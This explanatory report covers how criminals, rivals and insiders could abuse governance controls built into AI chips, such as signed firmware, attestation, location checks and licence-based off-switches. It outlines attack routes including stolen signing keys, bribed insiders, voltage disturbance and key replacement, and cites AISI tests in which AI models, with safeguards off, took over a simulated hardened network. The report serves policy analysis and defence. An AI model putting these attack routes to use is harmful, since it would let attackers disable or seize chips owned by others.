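# Third-party abuse of hardware-enabled AI governance: how criminals, rivals and insiders could misuse controls built into AI chips

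## What is hardware-enabled governance of AI chips, and what counts as third-party abuse?

Hardware-enabled governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips that run it. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Governments can monitor and ration these chips because they are physical goods and very few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022, but export rules apply at the point of sale, and the exporting government learns little afterwards about where a chip goes or what it does. A hardware-enabled mechanism would extend oversight beyond the sale. It is a function built into the chip, its firmware or its supporting hardware that helps to monitor, verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use.

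A hardware-enabled governance mechanism lets someone other than the owner get information about an AI chip or control it. Third-party abuse occurs when a criminal, a rival, a foreign spy service or a dishonest insider gains that ability and uses it against the owner. The potential harm depends heavily on the mechanism, because an attacker could do far less with a tool that reports which country a chip is in than with one that can stop the chip from working.

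### Firmware, keys and attestation

Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that starts the device and controls its hardware. It runs beneath the operating system, so someone who changes a chip's firmware can change what the chip does while the owner's programs look the same. Manufacturers therefore design chips to refuse firmware that lacks a valid digital signature.

A signing key is the secret number used to produce those signatures. Its holder combines it with a message to compute a signature, which anyone with the matching public number can check without learning the secret. The check shows that someone with the key signed exactly that message, but it cannot identify the signer, so a signature made with a stolen key also passes.

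AI chips rely on two kinds of signing key. The manufacturer keeps one on its own premises and uses it to sign firmware, which chips accept if it carries that signature. The other kind is unique to each chip. The factory fuses it into the silicon, and the chip uses it to sign statements about itself. A thief could use the manufacturer's key to send commands to chips, or a chip's own key to send false reports in that chip's name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed or existing mechanisms, describes both signed firmware and chip-specific keys in the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA.

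Attestation is a statement, signed with the chip's own key, that proves the chip's identity and the state of its software to a remote party. Typically the remote party sends a fresh random number, and the chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware and settings and signs it together with that number. The remote party then compares the fingerprint with a list of known-good values. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

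A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. A developer renting GPUs from a cloud company it does not entirely trust can ask for attestation first, then send its model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model) only if the answer is correct. The H100 has a trusted execution environment on the GPU itself, but NVIDIA designed it for customers who share a cloud. Ansari cites a finding by the research institute RAND that it does not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

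### Four families of mechanism

Location verification estimates where a chip is, and the leading method measures signal delay. Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, gives the example of a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a query, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

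Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the query, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. (Radio signals travel nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a verifier worried about a radio shortcut would set the limit at 1,500 kilometres.) The true distance is usually well below the limit because cables wind, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Measurements from several landmark servers give several circles, and the chip lies where they overlap.

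The response time sets only an upper limit on the chip's distance. A fast response proves that the responding device is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow response proves very little, since anyone on the network path can add delay and make the chip look farther away than it is. The measurement locates whatever device holds the chip's key, which is the chip itself only as long as nobody has copied the key.

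Delay-based checks are much coarser than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Ansari reports that IAPS estimated the cost at under $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmark servers. The only precision figure is third-hand. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That would correspond to roughly a third of a millisecond of round-trip delay, so the method cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also does not reveal who is using a chip. A later IAPS study, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, adds that the method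 provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Location verification by itself gives the operator of the landmark servers information about a chip's location but no control over the chip. Some designers would add control. Ansari describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working when it cannot verify its location. A faulty or manipulated measurement could then shut down the chip and disrupt the owner's business.

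An operating licence is a signed, limited permission that a chip must hold to keep running at full performance. The body that issues it, the authoriser, in effect decides whether other people's machines work. In a RAND design that Ansari summarises, a GPU whose licence has run out falls to 1% of its computing performance. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks features of Intel processors for payment. The engineer James Petrie has proposed a more drastic design, in which thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each disable a piece of essential logic when their allowance reaches zero. The RAND and Petrie designs are both deadman's switches, since the chip stops unless somebody renews the permission. The alternative is a kill command, a signed message that switches a chip off.

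Metering would measure how much computation goes into training a model. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of AI training, and regulators now rely on developers to report that figure themselves. A guarantee processor, a proposed auxiliary processor that monitors an AI chip's activity and checks it against agreed rules, would do the counting. In the version that Petrie and his co-workers call FlexHEG, it sits with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure that responds to tampering by erasing secrets or disabling the device. The guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data going into or out of the AI chip.

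In that position, the guarantee processor could block a computation as well as count it, so whoever writes its rules, and whoever signs changes to them, would have some control over every job on the chip. A cheaper option is to use the performance counters already in the H100. Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a determined opponent, because NVIDIA built them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces.

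Attested reports on workloads, the fourth family, would let a developer prove something about a job without handing over the model. For example, a developer might show that a training run stayed below a threshold, or that a particular safety test ran and gave a particular result. The regulator gets evidence but no direct power over the chip. The manufacturer still has a role, though a less visible one, because a report can be trusted only as far as the keys the manufacturer put into the hardware. For the largest models, reports must cover whole clusters to be useful. Ansari notes that the H100's protected mode did not extend to jobs across many GPUs, although NVIDIA had signalled wider support in a later generation.

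### What exists in December 2026

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing to a working system. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It consists of an agent (a small program) that customers install on their own servers and a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent collects data on the GPUs' power draw, temperature, utilisation and errors, and on the server's processors, memory, disks, network and drivers. NVIDIA keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

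The service also verifies integrity, daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA's launch post, the agent collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. An NVIDIA server then compares them with the values NVIDIA recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. This check, called attestation, works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On older Hopper chips, such as the H100, the service offers monitoring but not attestation.

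NVIDIA consistently denies in its documents that the tool can change how a chip runs. In its December 2025 announcement, it wrote that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations", and that its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology. The developers of the code, NVIDIA's *fleet intelligence agent*, also describe it as read-only in their notes. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but outsiders can check some of them because NVIDIA has published the agent's source code. They cannot use that code to check NVIDIA's cloud service or the GPU's firmware, and a future version of the agent could do more than the present one.

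It is unclear how the tool establishes location. TRT World reported in December 2025 that an NVIDIA official had described estimating it from communication delays with NVIDIA-run servers, much like the landmark method. But a June 2026 copy of NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes no delay measurement. Instead, customers manually sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country. NVIDIA may run a check that it left out of the guide, or may have added one since. If it has done neither, an auditor who looks up a chip's zone sees a label that the customer chose.

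Fleet Intelligence was at first optional for customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that NVIDIA had begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that on 30 November NVIDIA extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI processors, to combat smuggling. These companies will use the tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

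NVIDIA says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that no outside party has checked this figure, and NVIDIA gave no total from which to calculate a share. NVIDIA also gave no start date or list of chip models. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company did not disclose how it would enforce the requirement or penalise a refusal.

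Every stronger mechanism than this, including licence-based off-switches, is still only a proposal. Ansari's April 2026 ratings show how much development each family of mechanisms still needed. Engineers could build a "near-term" mechanism without fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and nobody has laid out a clear path to a "speculative" one.

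| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification in software, from signal delay | Near-term | Demonstrated on H100s; NVIDIA has not documented its own method |
| Location verification in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | Proposal |
| Remote attestation on existing commercial chips | Near-term | In use for integrity checks in Fleet Intelligence |
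| Attested reports on workloads | Requires R&D | Proposal |
| Metering on the chip or by a guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Proposal |
| Off-switches and hardware-enforced licences | Requires R&D | Proposal |
| Remote disablement of chips abroad | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Proposal |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and tested no devices. The estimated timescales are consistent with the ratings, though. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take 4 more years to spread widely enough to matter. A programme that began in April 2026 would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034.

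Legislation could speed this up. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae's summary of Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review does not specify who would issue the licences or how long they would last. In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules that would keep chips from booting without a proper export licence.

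A bill closer to passage, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips but would not provide for switching them off. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the Act cleared the last objection to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill.

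### Third-party abuse and its neighbours

Third-party abuse is the use of a hardware-enabled mechanism against a chip's owner or user by someone who is neither the owner nor the authority acting lawfully. This includes insiders who exceed their authority. For example, an employee of a future authoriser could accept a bribe from a cloud company's competitor to withhold the company's licences, even though it has broken no rule. The company's chips would slow drastically, and its customers would move to the competitor.

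Third-party abuse differs from evasion, in which a chip's owner cheats the regulator, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage so that the licence check gives the wrong result. It also differs from government abuse, in which the wrongdoer holds power legitimately. Ansari cites an example from earlier work on compute governance, in which corrupt or oppressive policymakers misuse a registry of AI chips.

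The three problems call for different defences, and most of the engineering literature addresses the first. Ansari's analysis of physical attacks assumes an adversary who has the device and wants to escape control. Such an adversary has to work chip by chip, which makes attacks on thousands of chips uneconomic even for a state. A third party usually does not have the chip and has to get in through a network, a stolen key, a bribed employee or a corrupted supplier, which may give it access to many chips at once. The defences can also conflict. An off-switch that no owner can remove protects well against evasion, but it leaves an honest owner unable to disable it if someone else gains control of it.

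Some cases are hard to classify. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors for American access, which the company denies. If the US government refused a licence under its published export rules, the Chinese owner might call that an abuse, but it would be a dispute about government power rather than third-party abuse. An intelligence agency that used the same channel for spying, outside the rule the channel exists to enforce, would be a third party. Likewise, a manufacturer acts for the authority when it withholds a licence on the authoriser's lawful instruction, but becomes a third party if it withholds one to punish a customer for buying a competitor's chips.

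## Who might abuse it, and what would they gain?

Outsiders could abuse a governance mechanism to make money, steal secrets, hurt a competitor or simply do damage. Licence-based off-switches do not exist yet, so there are no cases of abuse to count. The table instead lists who would have a motive and where each would probably begin.

| Abuser | Aim | Likely starting access | Wants the abuse noticed? |
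|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Payment for restarting chips, or for leaving them alone | A stolen login or a software flaw at the owner, authoriser or chipmaker | Yes, by the victim |
| Commercial rival | Delay a competitor, take its customers or learn its plans | Membership of the same licensing scheme; a bribed employee | No; it should look like a fault or ordinary enforcement |
| Insider at a chipmaker or authoriser | Money, revenge or relief from blackmail | Authorised access to signing systems or licence records | Usually not, unless the motive is revenge |
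| Model thief | A copy of the model weights | The network of the developer or its cloud company | No |
| Chip thief | Working chips to use or resell | A warehouse, lorry or data centre; leaked location records | No |
| Activist | Publicity, or a halt to AI work they oppose | Public-facing systems; a sympathetic employee | Yes, by everyone |
| Saboteur | Loss of computing power at a chosen moment | Access to a supplier or authoriser, prepared long in advance | Not before the chips stop |

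These aims call for different attacks, even on the same target. An extortionist, unlike a saboteur, has to be able to undo the damage, or the victim has no reason to pay. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that the chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy of an authoriser's licence-signing keys. That would suit a saboteur, but an extortionist would need to keep a copy to sell back. Stealing the keys without destroying them would not stop the chips in Petrie's design, because they fail only when licences stop arriving. It would let the thief issue unlimited licences, which is what someone with a large stock of stolen, locked chips needs.

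A model thief depends on secrecy because copying takes time. Frontier models occupy terabytes of storage, according to a RAND report on protecting model weights from theft (2024), and a developer who notices the copying can cut the connection. The reward may be large. RAND cites training-cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief would avoid spending roughly that much, but the estimates don't show what a buyer would pay for the copy.

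A commercial rival also wants to stay hidden, in its case because it has a name, assets and customers, and its victim can sue it. The rival might not need to hack anything if it could persuade the authority to act on a false report.

Insiders can act for themselves or give someone else access. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its report generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. An insider at an authoriser would be especially useful to a rival or an extortionist, since refusing licences is part of the authoriser's normal work and one more refusal might not look suspicious.

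### How capable are they?

Ansari's three tiers rank adversaries by what they could do to a chip in their possession. Commercial actors, in the lowest tier, would mostly alter firmware or exploit mistakes in how a chip checks its licence. Well-resourced non-state actors could also use commercially available equipment for selective physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's voltage or inferring its secrets from its power use. States have laboratories that can edit individual circuits.

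This scale fits chip thieves well, because a gang with locked chips faces the same engineering problem as an owner evading the rules, but it fits the other abusers badly. Ansari argues that protection is good enough against the lower two tiers if circumventing it costs more than complying. An extortionist would instead compare the cost of an attack with the likely ransom. Against states, Ansari's standard is that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find later, which does little for an owner whose chips have already stopped working.

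Ansari's warning about the supply chain does apply to these controls. A backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture would affect a whole production run. It could free the chips from control or give an outsider control over them.

Petrie's design has a similar emphasis. Its main adversary is a clandestine project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips, and most of its countermeasures are against unlocking. But Petrie also requires that nobody be able to exploit the off-switch circuits to block legitimate use, extract data or manipulate computations.

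RAND's scale has five "operational capacity" (OC) categories, which describe the whole operation, including people, time, money and prior access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them to study the theft of AI companies' research know-how. The last column below shows roughly where abusers of governance hardware fall on the scale.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Possible abusers |
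|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Lone activist |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure | Lone extortionist, small activist group |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have access but fewer resources | Extortion gang, insider, rival, criminal model thief |
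| OC4 | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | State-backed model thief or saboteur |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | State access built up over decades | The same, as a national priority |

The descriptions of attackers' resources also apply to governance hardware, since ten professionals with $1 million have the same skills whatever their target. RAND's ratings of which attacks are feasible do not apply, because RAND considered only the theft or copying of weights, and its experts counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. RAND left out attacks on a system's integrity (whether it works correctly) and availability (whether it works at all).

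Shutting down chips could be easier than stealing model weights in one respect, because the attacker does not have to move terabytes of data out of a guarded network. Interrupting licence renewals or sending one signed kill command might be enough. A signing key is also far smaller than a set of weights, so a thief could copy it faster. But the key's holder can keep it in a single hardened device and never needs to give researchers a copy.

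OC3 covers both insiders and crime syndicates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. This difference matters a great deal for an authoriser, because good network security may keep out a syndicate but will not stop an employee whose job is to approve licences.

The budgets are also a poor guide to what states can afford. RAND notes that a state reuses tools and access it has already paid for, so another attack costs much less than the first.

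### What is a shutdown worth to an extortionist?

If an attacker stopped 10,000 AI chips that each rent for $3 an hour, an illustrative price, the owner would lose $30,000 of computing an hour, or $720,000 a day. The daily loss would be $480,000 at $2 an hour and $1.2 million at $5. If the chips slowed to 1% of their performance instead of stopping, as in the RAND licensing design, the owner would keep $7,200 worth of computing a day at the $3 price.

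An extortionist would receive only what the owner agreed to pay. On purely financial grounds, the owner would pay at most the loss that paying avoids, multiplied by the chance that the attacker really restores the chips. If the authoriser could get the chips running again within six hours, paying would save at most $180,000. If recovery would take ten days, the saving could reach $7.2 million, and an owner who thought the attacker had a 50% chance of restoring the chips would pay no more than $3.6 million.

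Recovery time therefore strongly affects whether extortion pays, and the system's designers can influence how long recovery takes. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with emergency ways to deliver new ones, including satellite links and storage devices carried by hand. These delivery methods would help if an attacker had cut the network, but not if the attacker had destroyed the keys.

The rental figure leaves out several costs. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, and a sudden stop destroys the work done since the last save. If the last save was three hours earlier, the owner loses another $90,000 of computing, and each hour engineers spend checking and restarting the machines costs $30,000 more. When one training job runs across all 10,000 chips, stopping a few hundred may halt the rest until engineers rearrange the work. A cloud company might also owe refunds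 or lose customers, and a developer might miss a launch date. These last losses depend on contracts and competitors, so they can't be estimated from a standard hourly rate.

The figure can also be too high, because some chips may have been idle, some work may be able to wait, and the owner may be able to rent replacements.

Even so, the sums are large by the standards of organised crime. In this example, the $1 million ceiling for an OC3 operation equals about 33 hours of lost computing. Attacking the authoriser could be even more profitable, because one intrusion might stop many owners' chips and the attacker could demand money from each owner or from the authoriser.

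### How is AI changing attackers' capability?

RAND's categories are based on the assumption that a harder attack needs more skilled people, but AI is weakening that link. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the length of task the best models completed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above that trend.

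The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. To keep results comparable over time, AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which lowered the scores.

A test in December 2026 came closer to a real intrusion. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's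 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for five median runs.

That attacker could not buy the same service, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no human defenders, AISI had disabled one of Windows' main password protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since more money, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

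Attackers are already using AI against real targets. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but does not specify how much the AI contributed.

Criminals can avoid a company's safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry later estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, but used a different method, based on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, so the higher number does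 not show that the gap has widened.

If the lag stayed at seven months or less, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would appear by about July 2027. But AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. The results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, support that caution. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, but that it completed an older and weaker simulated network only once in ten attempts. In 41 tests of turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

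If hacking skill became easier to acquire, small extortion groups and activists would benefit most, because they mainly lack skill. Insiders would benefit less because they already have access, as would chip thieves, who would still have to get hold of the chips.

None of these results measures an attack on chip hardware. AISI's tasks cover software skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), which could help someone look for flaws in GPU firmware. They do not test whether a model can defeat a GPU's signature checks, extract a key fused into silicon or disturb a chip's voltage at the right moment. Zero Energy is more relevant to a break-in at the offices of a chipmaker or authoriser, where an intruder would look for a route to the signing system. But its goal was an administrator's credential on a Windows network, and a well-protected signing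 key would be kept in a separate device designed to protect it even from administrators.

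## What has happened to comparable remote-control systems?

As of December 2026, no third party is publicly known to have abused a governance function on AI chips. This is weak evidence that such functions are safe, because attackers have had little to abuse beyond NVIDIA's months-old monitoring service. A spy or thief who used its records would also have good reason to hide it.

Other industries have used remote off-switches for much longer. Some car dealers can immobilise the cars they sell, some electricity companies can cut off homes, and many employers can erase their staff's laptops and phones. Intruders have taken over several such systems.

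### The smart-meter warning

In 2010, energy companies in many countries were preparing to install electricity meters that they could switch off remotely. Britain alone planned to replace 47 million meters, according to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. The companies wanted the switch so they could move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment without going to court.

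Anderson and Fuloria's *Who controls the off switch?* argued that the remote off switch in smart meters would give attackers an easier way to black out a country. Until then, attackers would have had to damage power stations, transmission lines or substations, which were increasingly well defended. With smart meters, they could simply send a command to disconnect. They would target the commands, the meters' software and the cryptographic keys that authenticate both.

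In the paper's worst scenario, an attacker takes over the central control system, orders tens of millions of meters to cut the electricity supply, and then replaces their keys with ones the energy company does not know, so the company cannot restore power remotely. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand, some homes go without power for weeks, and replacing the meters takes years. Most of the lasting damage comes from the change of keys, and an AI chip that accepted new keys remotely would have the same weakness.

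Anderson and Fuloria considered attacks by hostile states, terrorists, environmental activists and criminals seeking a ransom, including disgruntled former employees. They also cited a past case in which thieves stole a machine that issued credit for prepayment meters and used it to sell electricity at a discount. Someone who stole an authoriser's keys could similarly sell licences for smuggled chips.

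The risk of theft is why they rejected the simplest remedy, an emergency "on" switch in every home. Customers who had not paid could use it too. AI chips present the same conflict between stopping evasion and protecting honest owners. Anderson and Fuloria instead discussed several ways to limit an attack or recover from it:

- **Delay.** The meter would warn the customer and wait, perhaps 14 days, before moving to prepayment, so an attack would become obvious before it took effect. This would not work for commands meant to cut demand during a power shortage, which cannot wait two weeks.
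- **Shared control.** Each meter would hold the keys of several energy companies, so another company could take over if one lost its key. But a thief with the second company's key could then use the same procedure to spread the attack. The paper therefore suggests that two companies, or a company and the regulator, should have to act together.
- **Rate limits.** The regulator's equipment would normally allow only a few thousand meters a day to change hands.
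- **A backup key.** The key's holder would keep it offline in a vault and use it to override a stolen one, as Microsoft did for Windows updates. The authors doubted that this would be enough if the attacker was an employee.
- **Avoiding the off command.** During a shortage, the company could raise a customer's price from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours instead of cutting the customer off.

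Rate limits also slow recovery, which matters for AI chips as well. At 4,000 meters a day, an attacker would need 1,000 days to take over a company with four million customers, but the company would need just as long to rescue those customers by the same route. The regulator would have to be able to lift the limit in an emergency, and an attacker would then try to gain that ability.

Anderson and Fuloria's paper warned about a system that Britain had not yet built. Italy's main electricity company had already installed over 30 million smart meters, and the paper reported no attack on them.

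### Five incidents

The table covers incidents in which someone gained, or may have gained, remote control of devices. It leaves out cases of leaked signing keys and of manufacturers locking out their own customers, which raise different questions.

| Incident | Attacker | Access used | Devices | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in Austin, Texas, 2010 | A former employee of the dealership, according to police | A former colleague's password | Over 100 | The dealership reset its passwords |
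| Viasat satellite modems, Europe, 2022 | A state: Britain, the EU and the US blamed Russia | A misconfigured remote-access appliance, then the network's management system | Tens of thousands | Some remote updates; nearly 30,000 replacement modems |
| Home and small-office routers at one US provider, 2023 | Unknown; investigators did not attribute it to a state | Unknown | Hundreds of thousands | New hardware |
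| Servers with AMI management firmware, 2025 | Unknown | A flaw that let attackers bypass the login | Unknown | A patch, available since March 2025 |
| Stryker's staff devices, 2026 | Linked to the Iranian state, according to the US | Reportedly an administrator account | Reportedly nearly 80,000 | Factories, ordering and distribution restored within about a month |

The Austin case is the smallest but the closest to third-party abuse of a governance mechanism. The dealership, Texas Auto Center, sold cars on credit and fitted them with GPS devices that could stop them from starting if the buyer fell behind on payments. The seller therefore kept some control over a car in the buyer's possession to enforce a rule. Region locking for AI chips would likewise combine tracking with a way to disable the chip.

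Police said that a 20-year-old man fired by a car dealership used a former colleague's password to disable customers' cars and set off their horns, according to CBS News' *Did Internet Hacker Disable 100 Cars?*. He would have needed little technical skill, because dealers sent the commands through an ordinary website. The dealership at first blamed mechanical faults, while some owners missed work, called tow trucks or disconnected their batteries to silence the horns. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that the trouble stopped only when the dealership reset its passwords. Both reports describe an arrest and a criminal charge, but neither covers a trial.

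Stryker, an American medical technology company, managed its devices itself, and attackers used its own management tool against it. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they remotely erased tens of thousands of employee devices on 11 March 2026. An unnamed source quoted by the news site BleepingComputer, and relayed by the security company SOCRadar, put the number at nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. The attackers claimed over 200,000 systems, according to MassDevice, but they had an interest in exaggerating.

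SOCRadar also describes how the attackers reportedly took over an administrator's account, created a new and more powerful one, and used the ordinary "wipe" function of Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage staff devices. Stryker has not confirmed that full sequence. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no sign of malware, but on 23 March they said the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity.

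A group called Handala claimed the attack. The US Justice Department describes Handala as one of several public personas of a hacking unit in Iran's intelligence ministry, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026). The department seized four of the unit's web domains, and Handala's site was working again a day later.

The Viasat attack, the best documented of the five, took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* notes that British, EU and US statements attributed it to Russia. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, the attackers entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device meant to admit only authorised users to a private network. They then reached the part of the network that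 manages customers' modems and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Aerospace America reports that a Johns Hopkins study and an independent researcher who examined one of the modems agree with Viasat about the point of entry.

The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers there and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. An attack on an authoriser that served several countries could likewise spread beyond the chip owner the attacker meant to target.

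The router case involved "hundreds of thousands" of routers at a single internet provider, with ActionTec the main manufacturer affected, according to the revised findings of a research team at the American network company Lumen (2024). The team's scans showed a drop of about 179,000 internet addresses with ActionTec equipment between 27 and 28 October 2023. The team suspects that other models disappeared from its scans because the provider was trying to contain the damage. The often-cited figure of 600,000 destroyed devices, which The Hacker News (2024) gave for three router models, predates the revision.

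Lumen also could not establish how the attacker got in, though it suspected weak passwords or an exposed administrative interface. It never recovered the code that destroyed the routers. The case shows that an attacker can remotely ruin a very large number of devices, but not that anyone misused the provider's own management system.

The AMI flaw involves the hardware most similar to AI chips. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians control the server even when the server is switched off. AMI supplies widely used firmware for these controllers, and a flaw in it let attackers bypass the login. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited (CISA, 2025).

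Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that the AMI flaw, which the company discovered, was the first vulnerability in a baseboard management controller (BMC) to reach CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It says that attackers could make servers restart endlessly or damage them with excess voltage, and that AI data centres rely on these controllers to monitor GPUs' temperature and power. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and its report describes possible attacks, not observed ones. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* found no public reports describing actual attacks. It reported that more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems were exposed to the internet when Eclypsium disclosed the flaw.

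### Valid commands and slow repairs

In Austin, at Viasat and, if the reports are right, at Stryker, the devices carried out commands sent through the proper management system. Stricter signature checks on each device would not have helped, because an intruder who controls the management system can still produce commands that pass. Defences have to limit who can issue a command and how many devices one command can reach.

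A week after the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) advised organisations to require a second administrator's approval before anyone could wipe devices, a simple form of the shared control that Anderson and Fuloria had proposed sixteen years earlier. An intruder who could create the second administrator could easily defeat that rule alone, and SOCRadar's report of a newly created account suggests this is possible. CISA also advised requiring a second approval for changes to administrators' permissions, which addresses this weakness.

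A rate limit would have helped even if both approvals failed. With a cap of 1,000 wipes a day, a three-hour attack could have erased at most 1,000 of Stryker's devices, instead of the nearly 80,000 reportedly erased. Few companies need to erase that many in a day, so the cap would rarely disrupt normal use.

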